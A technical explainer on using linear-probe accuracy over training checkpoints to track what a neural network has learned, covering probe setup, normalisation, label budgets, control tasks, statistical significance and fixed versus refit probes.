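# Probe accuracy on frozen activations as a measure of training progress, and when its rankings mislead

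## What a probe on frozen activations measures

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of an input, such as the object in a photograph or the part of speech of a word, from the numbers a neural network computes internally. The network's own weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. Probe accuracy is the share of examples the probe labels correctly, measured on examples that weren't used to train it. When researchers train a new probe on each of several copies of the network saved at successive points in training, the accuracies form a curve. They often read this curve as a record of what the network has learned so far and as a guide to which copy to keep.

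### Activations, readout and checkpoints

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The numbers that come out of a layer for a given input are its activations, and they form a vector: ResNet-50, a common image network, ends in 2,048 of them per picture. One step then remains, the readout, which maps the last activations to the output, such as one score per class. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, write the whole network as

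$$f(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(x),$$

where the encoder $\phi$ covers every layer up to the final activations and the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ is the readout. Language models have the same shape. There the readout gives a score to every word or word fragment in the vocabulary.

Training changes a model's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step, and frozen activations are activations from a checkpoint whose weights are held fixed.

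### What the training loss leaves out

Every training run already produces a loss curve, but training loss does not always track performance on new data, which is one reason to use a second measure. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early and generalises to unseen ones only much later, so its training loss is already low while it still fails on new data. Chou and colleagues pair grokking with epoch-wise double descent, in which training loss falls steadily while error on new data rises for a time and then falls.

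Developers of language models face a milder version of this problem. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* that perplexity, a rescaled form of the loss, tends to flatten while scores on particular tasks keep changing. Measuring those scores directly requires the model to generate answers that are then graded, which took about an hour per checkpoint for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open language model.

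The gap is widest in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data by doing a task constructed from the data itself. The loss measures performance on that task, which is only a means of learning useful activations. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) trained image networks to pick out two altered views of the same picture from a large batch. With only one kind of alteration, the networks could do this almost perfectly while their activations remained poor for object recognition. When the alteration was cropping, the researchers suspected that the networks were relying on colour, because patches of one picture have similar colours and colour histograms are enough to tell pictures apart. Adding random colour distortion made the task harder and the activations much better.

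The loss can also keep improving after useful learning has stopped. In *DIET-CP* (2025), the loss kept falling after probe accuracy on medical images had levelled off. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small encoders on synthetic images generated from three known factors. In nine of ten runs, those factors abruptly became harder to read from the activations while the loss kept falling.

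### The linear probe

To probe a checkpoint, researchers run labelled examples through it and store the activation vector $h_i$ of each example beside its label $y_i$. They then fit a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, which belong to the probe alone, so as to minimise the cross-entropy over $n$ training examples:

$$\min_{W,b}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big[\mathrm{softmax}(W h_i + b)\big]_{y_i}$$

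The softmax function turns the scores $Wh_i+b$ into positive numbers that add up to one, which serve as class probabilities. The cross-entropy is small when the probe puts high probability on the right label. With $W$ and $b$ settled, the probe assigns each of $m$ held-out examples the class with the highest score, $\hat{y}_j$, and its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_j = y_j],$$

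where the last term is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The protocol in *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) runs all of this five times with different random seeds and takes the mean. If the property is a quantity and not a class, linear regression replaces the classifier. Kakati, for example, reports held-out $R^2$, the share of the variation in a factor that the regression accounts for.

No gradient from the probe reaches the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, draw the connection with the symbol for a diode, an electrical part that lets current through in only one direction. The interpretation of probe accuracy depends on this one-way connection. If the probe's errors could change the network's weights, the network would start to learn the probe's labels, and the accuracy would measure what the network can be taught.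 That would be fine-tuning, which is further training of the network's weights on a labelled task.

The probe's held-out accuracy is a practical measure of how close a layer's activations come to being linearly separable. Two classes are linearly separable in a layer when a flat boundary, the set of points where $w \cdot h + b = 0$, separates every example of one class from every example of the other. Real activations seldom meet this condition.

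Why not measure the information in a layer directly? Alain and Bengio began there and found that it answers the wrong question. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so no layer can know more about the label than the raw input does. In terms of conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once the activations are known,

$$\mathbb{H}[Y \mid X] \le \mathbb{H}[Y \mid A_1] \le \dots \le \mathbb{H}[Y \mid A_K],$$

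for input $X$ and successive layers $A_1,\dots,A_K$. By this standard a deep network only ever destroys information. Their illustration is a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of the same file: the bytes lack nothing, but a person can only use the photograph. So they redefined information, for their purposes, as "immediate suitability for a linear classifier". That suits networks whose own readout is linear, since the earlier layers have to bring the data into a form that such a readout can use. It also makes the fit a convex problem, one in which an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Alain and Bengio insist on this point, because the measurement only makes sense if the probe is the best possible linear classifier or close to it.

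A probe is small only in relative terms. One that predicts the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, from the 2,048 final activations of ResNet-50 has just over two million weights of its own.

### Where the practice came from

A high probe score at an early checkpoint can come largely from the network's architecture, even if the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of a small, untrained image network for handwritten digits cut probe error from 8% to 2%. Random layers can also raise probe error. When they gave an untrained 32-layer network data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly at the input, probe error rose with depth towards 50%, the rate expected from random guessing.

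"Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" makes its best case for probes as a diagnostic tool with a deliberately absurd network of 128 layers, in which an extra connection carried the input straight to layer 64. The extra connection made the network trainable, and the loss went down as it should, with no sign of a problem. But probes at every layer showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half of the network, even after long training.

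They also had to limit how much computation the probes took. For Inception v3, a large image network that took two weeks to train on ImageNet, they fitted probes at four points in training. Because some layers had over 400,000 activations, they kept a random 1,000 per layer. They had earlier planned to fit about twenty probes to every hourly checkpoint, but gave this up because it would have required several thousand probes.

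Researchers in self-supervised vision arrived at probes separately, because they needed a way to score networks trained without labels. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), which appeared some months before the work on probes, froze networks after self-supervised training and trained linear classifiers on their internal layers to classify ImageNet pictures. By 2020, Chen and colleagues described linear evaluation as a widely used protocol, with test accuracy as "a proxy for representation quality". Their headline result was a probe accuracy of 76.5% on ImageNet, which matched a supervised ResNet-50. These researchers use the probe more to score networks than to diagnose them. Some groups now probe during training. *IdEst* (2026) distinguishes offline probing, the standard protocol, from online probing, in which a linear classifier trains alongside the network.

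Language researchers use probes for a third purpose, to find out which linguistic properties a model's activations encode. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys this work and the methodological objections to it.

### Three questions put to one curve

Let $a_t$ be the probe accuracy at checkpoint $t$. People use the sequence $a_1, a_2, \dots$ for at least three purposes, each of which requires a stronger assumption than the one before.

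A single value of $a_t$ well above chance shows that a linear classifier can read the property at this checkpoint, provided that the probe used structure in the activations and did not just memorise labels, which control experiments can check. A low value is less conclusive. Kakati interprets the drop in those nine runs as showing that the factors had become harder to read, and cautions that some other readout might still recover them.

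To tell when a property became readable during training, the probe scores from different checkpoints have to be comparable, so that a rise in the curve comes from the network and not from the probe. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) fitted a probe that marks out objects in pictures, and its score on the same frozen network rose from 0.49 to 0.55 to 0.60 as the probe was trained for 25, 50 and 100 epochs (passes through the data). If those scores had come from three checkpoints whose probes were trained for different lengths of time, the network would have seemed to be learning. The untrained network matters too, as the handwritten digits showed, because a property that was readable at the start did not become so through training.

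Let $p_t$ be the task performance of checkpoint $t$, meaning the score the network gets through its own readout or after fine-tuning. Choosing a checkpoint by its probe accuracy $a_t$ assumes that $a_s > a_t$ implies $p_s > p_t$. This can fail even when the measurements are perfectly comparable, because the probe replaces the part of the network that produces the answer. The network's readout may not yet use all the information the encoder provides, and fine-tuning can use structure that no linear classifier can.

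Training a probe to predict task success ties its score more closely to the model's performance. Liu and colleagues trained probes to predict from a language model's activations how likely it was to solve each problem. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which measures how well a prediction ranks successes above failures and is 0.5 for guessing. On a pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 3, a linear probe averaged 0.58 over six benchmarks, the same as a prediction from the loss. A small transformer probe that used activations from many layers reached 0.79 and cut evaluation time from an hour to about three minutes.

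### Comparing two orderings

Whether probe accuracy ranks checkpoints as the task does is something researchers can measure. The usual tool is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank $n$ items by each of two measures, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The value is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The formula holds when there are no ties; with ties, $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. Because $\rho$ depends only on order, it can still be 1 when every probe reading is ten points too low.

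Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, supply numbers for an example. They pretrained networks of many sizes by one method and scored each of them both by linear probe and after fine-tuning on all the ImageNet labels. Six of the networks, with rank 1 for the lowest score:

| Network | Probe accuracy (%) | Rank | Fine-tuned accuracy (%) | Rank |
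|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.7 | 1 | 76.3 | 1 |
| ResNet-101 | 73.6 | 2 | 78.2 | 2 |
| ResNet-152 | 74.5 | 3 | 79.3 | 4 |
| ResNet-50, double width | 75.6 | 4 | 79.1 | 3 |
| ResNet-101, double width | 77.0 | 5 | 80.7 | 5 |
| ResNet-152, double width | 77.4 | 6 | 81.1 | 6 |

Two neighbours in the ranking swap places, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/210 \approx 0.94$. Agreement this close is not typical when the pretraining methods differ. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) describes probe accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy as largely uncorrelated, and in *Lorentz symmetry in self-supervised representation learning* (2026) two methods swap places after fine-tuning.

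The rank correlation also depends on which items are ranked. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) reports that the loss of its self-supervised method has a rank correlation of about 0.85 with probe accuracy, and of nearly 0.99 after a rescaling, and proposes choosing models by the loss alone, without labels. The items it ranked were training runs with different settings. Kakati's encoders, whose loss kept improving as their factors became harder to read, were trained with a reduced version of the same method. The two results are compatible because one compares separate runs and the other follows single runs through time. A high $\rho$ across separate networks, which may differ by several points of accuracy, is therefore weak evidence about neighbouring checkpoints of one run, which can differ so little that noise in the probe decides their order.

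## Setting up the measurement so that checkpoints can be compared

Probe scores from two checkpoints are comparable when only the network's weights differ between the measurements. The researcher chooses the property and its labelled examples, which activations to read, what kind of probe to train and on how many labels, and which checkpoints to save. If any of these choices changes from one checkpoint to the next, the curve can show a change that didn't happen in the network. Even when the choices stay the same, a poor one can hide a real change.

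### The property and its labelled examples

A probe's labels should not be predictable from anything easier than the property being measured. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, trained a linear probe on π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The probe predicted how much of the robot's task remained, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. But its prediction hardly changed when the researchers swapped the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, so the probe was probably using only the images. Its score over training would not reflect any improvement in how the model connects the instruction with the images.

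One remedy is to build the examples in minimal pairs, which share every word except the ones that decide the label. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, made six datasets this way, each with up to a million labels. A pair for truth judgement consists of "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", which is true, and the same sentence with "Marine Corps", which is false. A probe can't predict the label from the name or the verb, because each occurs once with each label.

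The split between training and test examples matters too. Wu and Wei held out whole relations, so a probe trained on birthplaces and employers, for example, was tested on kinds of fact absent from its training data. Even so, a classifier given one statement at a time could use spelling to reach an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about people's given names. Whatever the split, the training and test examples should be the same at every checkpoint. Otherwise the curve also reflects random differences between the samples.

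### Token position

A language model computes an activation vector for each token (a word or word fragment) at each layer. A researcher can use the vector from one token or pool the vectors from several. The simpler of Wu and Wei's two probes reads the last token of the prompt, which in the Qwen2.5 models is a line break from the chat template, not part of the statement. A different template at a later checkpoint would put a different token there, so Wu and Wei used the same template for base models and the post-trained models built on them.

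They also compared the last token with a weighted average of the last 64 positions, where the probe learns the weights. With 100 labels, the last token's AUROC was higher by 0.028 to 0.065, depending on the model, but with 10,000 labels the learned average was better by 0.025 to 0.046. The probe needs more labels to learn the weights, so the best choice for a small labelled set may be wrong for a large one.

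### Layer

In all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the best single layer on truth judgement was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network, and its AUROC was 0.018 to 0.085 higher than the last layer's. A researcher who probes only the last layer will underestimate how much a probe can read from the activations, and by a different amount for each network.

Choosing the layer with the highest test score causes a subtler error. Suppose 30 layers have the same true accuracy and each test score has a standard error of one point. If the errors were independent, the best of the 30 scores would exceed the true accuracy by about two points on average. The real bias is smaller because the layers share their test items, but it varies between checkpoints. It is large when many layers are about equally good and small when one stands out. The layer should therefore be chosen on a third set of examples,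 the validation set.

Experimenters also have to decide whether to probe the same layer throughout the run. A single layer's score can fall because the property has become easier to read from another layer. Choosing the best layer at each checkpoint, using validation data, gives the network's best score but hides these shifts. Plotting every layer's score avoids the problem if there is enough compute.

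### Probe type and penalty

A nonlinear probe, usually a small network with one or two hidden layers, can find structure that a linear probe misses. The gain depends on the task. For truth judgement, adding a hidden layer of 256 units changed AUROC by an average of −0.001 across 13 language models. For object recognition, *Towards Democratizing Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2023) reports that the same image network scored 65.6% with a linear probe and 68.5% with a nonlinear one. Switching probes halfway through a run could therefore add about three points to the curve.

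Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to keep a probe from fitting noise:

$$\min_{W,b}\; L(W,b) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the size of the activations. If all activations double between two checkpoints, weights half as large give exactly the same predictions, and the penalty on them is only a quarter of what it was. The same $\lambda$ now constrains the probe less, and the score may change although the activations carry the same information in the same arrangement. Putting the activations on a common scale removes this effect. Wu and Wei did so and then chose among eight penalties, from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{3}$, separately for each random seed. What has to stay constant along the curve is the procedure, including how many settings it tries.

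### Normalising the activations

The choice of scale can decide which of two networks looks better. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, took published image networks from several self-supervised methods and probed each one with the settings that other methods' developers had used. They then repeated some of the tests with batch normalisation before the probe. This step subtracts the mean $\mu_j$ of each activation and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$,

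$$\hat h_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2 + \epsilon}},$$

with a tiny $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. The ImageNet accuracies of three of the networks, in per cent, were:

| Network | DINO's probe settings | MoCo v3's probe settings | DINO's, normalised | MoCo v3's, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 76.86 | 70.53 | 76.27 | 75.26 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.84 | 73.20 | 73.10 | 72.10 |
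| MAE (a larger network) | 32.30 | 59.09 | 67.40 | 67.35 |

Without normalisation, DINO scores 29 points higher than MoCo v3 or almost three points lower, depending on the probe's learning rate, batch size and similar settings. Normalisation makes DINO's lead about three points in both cases.

In principle the step makes no difference to a linear probe without a penalty, because any classifier of $\hat h$ is also a classifier of $h$ with rescaled weights. So MoCo v3's 25-point gain from a change of settings must come mostly from probes that stopped far short of the best linear classifier. Lee and colleagues trace the problem to the spread of the activations, which differed widely between methods. A probe can correct a shifted mean by changing only its bias $b$, but it has to rescale every weight to correct the spread.

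Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, found the same pattern in a larger set of 26 networks. Normalising the activations hardly affected some networks and greatly helped others, especially those trained to fill in masked parts of an image. With normalised activations, linear probes ranked the networks almost exactly as a nearest-neighbour classifier did (rank correlation 0.99). That classifier labels an image by the most similar training images and needs no training of its own. They also used one probe recipe for all networks, reasoning that separately tuned recipes would have confounded the comparison.

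These experiments compared finished networks, but activations also change scale during a training run, so probe settings tuned on the last checkpoint may work poorly on the first. The safe practice is to compute $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ separately at each checkpoint, using only the probe's training examples.

### How many labels

Changing the number of labels can change a probe score as much as a long stretch of training does. Wu and Wei probed intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 3 on truth judgement and reported the error as 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 means guessing. With a million labels, the error of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.105 at the end of the second. The released base model had an error of 0.111. With 1,000 labels, the released model's error was 0.21, which would place it somewhere in the middle of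 the first stage if compared with the million-label scores.

The label budget also determines which differences are visible. After pretraining, OLMo 3 was trained further on example answers and then on preferences between answers. With 1,000 labels, the preference training lowered the 7B model's error from 0.16 to 0.14. With a million labels, the errors of all the post-trained versions were within 0.002 of each other.

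A formula that Wu and Wei fitted to the Qwen2.5 models helps to explain this. For a probe that reads all layers and tokens, the error with $D$ labels is roughly

$$E(D) = E_\infty + (0.5 - E_\infty)\,\frac{D_0}{D + D_0},$$

where $E_\infty$ is the floor that the error approaches with unlimited labels, and $D_0$ is the number of labels that brings it halfway there from chance. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway, and the largest, with 72 billion, only 240. At 1,000 labels the formula gives errors of about 0.46 and 0.14, a gap of 0.32. At a million labels the measured errors were 0.18 and 0.056, a gap of 0.12. A low-label score thus mixes two things, how well a probe can do in the end and how fast it gets there. Wu and Wei fitted the formula to finished models of different sizes, and to apply it to the checkpoints of one run is an extrapolation,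 though a plausible one.

Either budget can be appropriate, but a low-label score is the relevant one if labels will be scarce when the network is in use. Running the whole curve at both a small and a large budget shows which kind of change took place. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that combines all budgets. The probe trains on a growing part of the data and, at each stage, predicts the next block of labels. The sum of its losses, in bits, is the length of a code for the labels, which is short only if the probe does well early on.

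### Which checkpoints, and when to probe them

Wu and Wei's checkpoints of the 7B model come from steps 10,000, 30,000, 100,000, 300,000, 700,000 and 1,413,814 of stage one. Each step number is between two and just over three times the one before. Six equally spaced checkpoints would have started near step 236,000 and missed everything earlier. Growing intervals suit a process that changes fastest at the start, but a rise and a fall within one of the long later intervals can cancel out and go undetected.

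Changes in the training procedure need checkpoints on both sides. The second stage of OLMo 3's pretraining lasted 47,684 steps, about 3% as long as the first, and the error fell by another 0.046 between the end of the first stage and the end of the second. On a curve plotted only against step number, this drop would look sudden, and readers might look for a cause inside the model. Wu and Wei's series also lacks a checkpoint from step 0, so it can't be used to measure how much was readable before training began.

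An online probe is trained alongside the network, so it needs no stored checkpoints and gives a score at any moment, but its labels must be ready before the run starts. An offline probe is trained afterwards on saved checkpoints, which leaves more time to collect labels. Bordes and colleagues compared the two on a network trained with SimCLR, a common self-supervised method. They found that the online and offline scores of linear probes were well correlated and differed little, and that the linear probes never overfitted. Nonlinear offline probes did overfit, with validation scores that peaked after a few epochs and then fell, so they need a stopping rule.

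This supports online linear probes as a low-compute way to monitor a run. But they can mislead when used to compare neighbouring checkpoints, even if their overall scores agree with those of offline probes. The online probe at step $t$ has learned mostly from the activations of earlier steps. If the network changes quickly, the probe lags behind, and its score dips even when a probe trained from scratch on the same checkpoint would do as well as before. Training a new offline probe for each checkpoint can avoid the lag, although some researchers deliberately apply one fixed probe to all checkpoints.

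### What a probe can memorise

High accuracy can come from the probe and not from the network, and a result that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how easily. Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, with no special alignment among them, and label each one at random with one of two classes. The note *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives an approximation for the share of all $2^n$ labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate perfectly:

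$$\frac{C(n,d)}{2^n} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\!\left(d\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}} - \sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}}\right)\right].$$

The error function, erf, rises from −1 to 1 and is 0 at 0. Its argument here is 0 when $n = 2d$, so half of all labellings are separable when there are twice as many points as dimensions. For large $d$, the separable fraction falls abruptly as $n$ passes $2d$. A linear probe on the 2,048 final activations of ResNet-50 can fit nearly every random labelling of 3,800 pictures, half of the labellings of 4,096, and almost none of the labellings of 4,400. Real activations often lie close to a space of fewer dimensions, which lowers the number of pictures whose random labels a probe can fit. The number of dimensions they fill can also change during training.

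Perfect accuracy on the training examples therefore means little when there are fewer than about $2d$ of them. Testing on held-out examples partly protects against this problem. If every example has its own random label, a probe that has memorised the training set still scores at chance on new examples. But memorisation can raise test accuracy when something from the training set recurs in the test set, as words do in language.

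Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this into a measurement. Their property was the part of speech of each word in a collection of parsed English text, with 45 possible tags. For the control task they drew a random tag for every distinct word and gave it to all occurrences of that word, whatever the sentence. Only by recognising the word and remembering its arbitrary tag can a probe do well. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

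$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{task}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

They applied it to the first layer of ELMo, a language model of the time:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

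All four probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached most of its score by memorising words. Smaller hidden layers, less training data and the right penalty on the weights all helped, but dropout, the most common way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. When probes had to predict a harder property, which word each word grammatically depends on, one with a single hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control task than on the real one.

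Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes on two layers of ELMo. Accuracy was 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 compared with 26.0, because the control score fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there rely on it. Similarly, a small fall in probe accuracy between two checkpoints may mean that word identity has become harder to read from the activations, while the network represents grammar as well as before. Running the control task at every checkpoint would reveal this.

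Other researchers dispute what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that these tasks look nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model simply memorises each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting a language model scored 74.48% on a control task. Its selectivity of 19.80 was the lowest of any probe in the study, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activations can't help a probe predict random labels.

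These objections are strongest when selectivity is used as an absolute grade for a probe. If the probe and control labels stay the same across checkpoints, the control score still shows whether memorising has become easier or harder. It is best plotted separately, because selectivity can rise when the control score falls, even if accuracy on the real task does not improve.

A control task should target whatever shortcut the data offers, which need not be word identity. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when researchers patch it into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label. Another shuffles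 the real labels among the vectors at each position, so position remains just as predictive. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a less specific control for the robot model, shuffling all the labels. Probes with the true labels scored far higher at every probe size they tried.

### Untrained networks and surface words

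A control task tests the probe. To measure what training has added, researchers can run the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang placed an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors, which carry no information about the sentence around a word. A linear probe on this network scored 96.3% for part of speech, against 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers, so almost all of the trained layers' accuracy was available without any training on context. The trained layers led by more on grammatical dependency, scoring 89.7% and 84.5% against 79.9%.

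Training the probe on fewer labels can widen the lead of trained networks over untrained ones. In an earlier experiment by Zhang and Bowman, which Hewitt and Liang summarise, the two scored almost the same on part of speech until the researchers cut the probe's training set, and then the trained networks did significantly better. With abundant labels, the probe could make up for what the untrained network lacked.

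When training starts from an already trained model, that model is the right baseline. Bhardwaj and colleagues probed the vision-language model that π0.5 was built from, then π0.5 after large-scale training on robot data, and then a version fine-tuned on particular tasks. Probes could predict the remaining task time from all three, but they did much better after the robot training, and fine-tuning added little. If the researchers had probed only the fine-tuned model, they could have credited fine-tuning with the whole effect.

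A surface-word baseline is a classifier that uses only which words occur in the text, without the network. Wu and Wei ran one on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on each of the 14 public safety datasets where they could score it. The baseline doesn't depend on the checkpoint, so it is a horizontal line on a plot of probe accuracy against training. If the probe's curve is below that line, the network may only be passing on its input words in a readable form. A curve above the line still needs the other controls, because word order and spelling are surface cues too.

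### How large a difference has to be

Suppose that a probe labels 95% of 500 test items correctly. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent items is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{500}} \approx 0.0097,$$

or about one percentage point. If a second checkpoint has a similar accuracy on 500 different items, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 1.4 points. At the usual 5% level, the two scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or 2.7 points, to be told apart. A gap of one point would need about 3,650 items per checkpoint. With 36,000, the size of each of Wu and Wei's test sets, the threshold for accuracy falls to about 0.3 points.

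Testing both checkpoints on the same items does better at no extra cost. Much of the error in a single score comes from the luck of drawing easy or hard items, and that luck affects both checkpoints alike. In the difference between them it largely cancels:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat p_A) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat p_B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat p_A, \hat p_B),$$

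and the covariance is positive when the same items tend to be hard for both.

Only the items on which two probes disagree help show which checkpoint is better. Suppose checkpoint A scores 475 of 500 and checkpoint B scores 483, a gap of 1.6 points. If the scores are treated as independent samples, a gap this size could easily arise by chance. But suppose the probes disagree on only 12 items, of which B gets 10 right and A gets 2. If the checkpoints were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the gap is just significant at the 5% level. Wu and Wei used this method, called a sign test, to compare two rules for choosing a probe. The rules gave different results in 92 cases, and theirs was better in 60. If the rules were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.005.

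Both calculations assume that the test items are independent. The two halves of a minimal pair are not independent, and neither are words from the same sentence, so the effective number of items is smaller than the count. Resampling whole pairs or sentences, and recomputing the difference each time, gives a more accurate interval. This interval still omits variation from the probe's training set and random seed, which can be measured only by training the probe repeatedly. A run with 21 checkpoints has 20 comparisons between neighbours, and on average one of them will be significant at the 5% level even if nothing has changed.

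## Fitting a new probe at every checkpoint or reusing one

A researcher can train a new probe at every checkpoint (a refit probe) or train one probe at a single checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others (a fixed probe). Let $A_{s,t}$ be the accuracy at checkpoint $t$ of a probe trained at checkpoint $s$. The refit curve is then $A_{1,1}, A_{2,2}, A_{3,3}, \dots$, and a probe fixed at the first checkpoint gives $A_{1,1}, A_{1,2}, A_{1,3}, \dots$

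Fitting a new probe at every checkpoint tests whether a linear classifier can predict the property from the activations at all, while reusing one probe tests whether the same weights and threshold still work. A high score from the reused probe means that the property is still linearly decodable, but a low score could mean either that the activations no longer encode the property or that they encode it differently.

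### A rotation that loses no information

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the examples of two classes form round clouds centred on $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe trained here assigns examples with a positive first coordinate to the first class and gets 97.7% right. Further training then turns all the activations about the origin by an angle $\theta$:

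$$h' = Rh, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

The centre of the first cloud moves to $(2\cos\theta, 2\sin\theta)$. The fixed probe still uses only the first coordinate, so the distance from its boundary to each centre shrinks from 2 to $2\cos\theta$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(2\cos\theta)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

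| Angle | Fixed probe (%) | Refit probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| 30° | 95.8 | 97.7 |
| 60° | 84.1 | 97.7 |
| 90° | 50.0 | 97.7 |
| 180° | 2.3 | 97.7 |

At 90° one cloud lies directly above the other, and the fixed probe does no better than guessing. The rotation loses no information, because rotating the activations back restores them exactly. The network's answers also stay the same if the encoder now produces $R\,\phi(x)$ and training has changed the readout to $W_{\text{out}}R^{-1}$, since $W_{\text{out}}R^{-1}R\,\phi(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(x)$.

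A shift can have the same effect. If training adds 5 to the first coordinate of every example, the fixed probe puts nearly everything in the first class and is right half the time. AUROC would not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example $x^+$ gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one $x^-$:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big),$$

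with ties counted as half. Accuracy and AUROC can therefore give different verdicts on the same fixed probe. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation of each activation at every checkpoint also removes a shift, so it matters whether a fixed probe keeps the old values or gets new ones.

### How far the activations of real models turn

Moderate turns often do little harm in real activations, which have thousands of dimensions. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with the same alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: a chat assistant and a distilled model fine-tuned on text written by a stronger reasoning model. The direction from the average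 harmless prompt to the average harmful one had turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

If each class's activations form a round cloud, a turn by $\theta$ preserves a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes, or 82% at 35°. On the distilled models, the fixed probes kept more, 88% to 98% of the separation that new probes found, probably because part of the turn was in directions perpendicular to the probe's weight vector, which don't affect its score. AUROC also responds little to changes in separation near the top of its scale. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, losing a tenth of the separation lowers an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.91.

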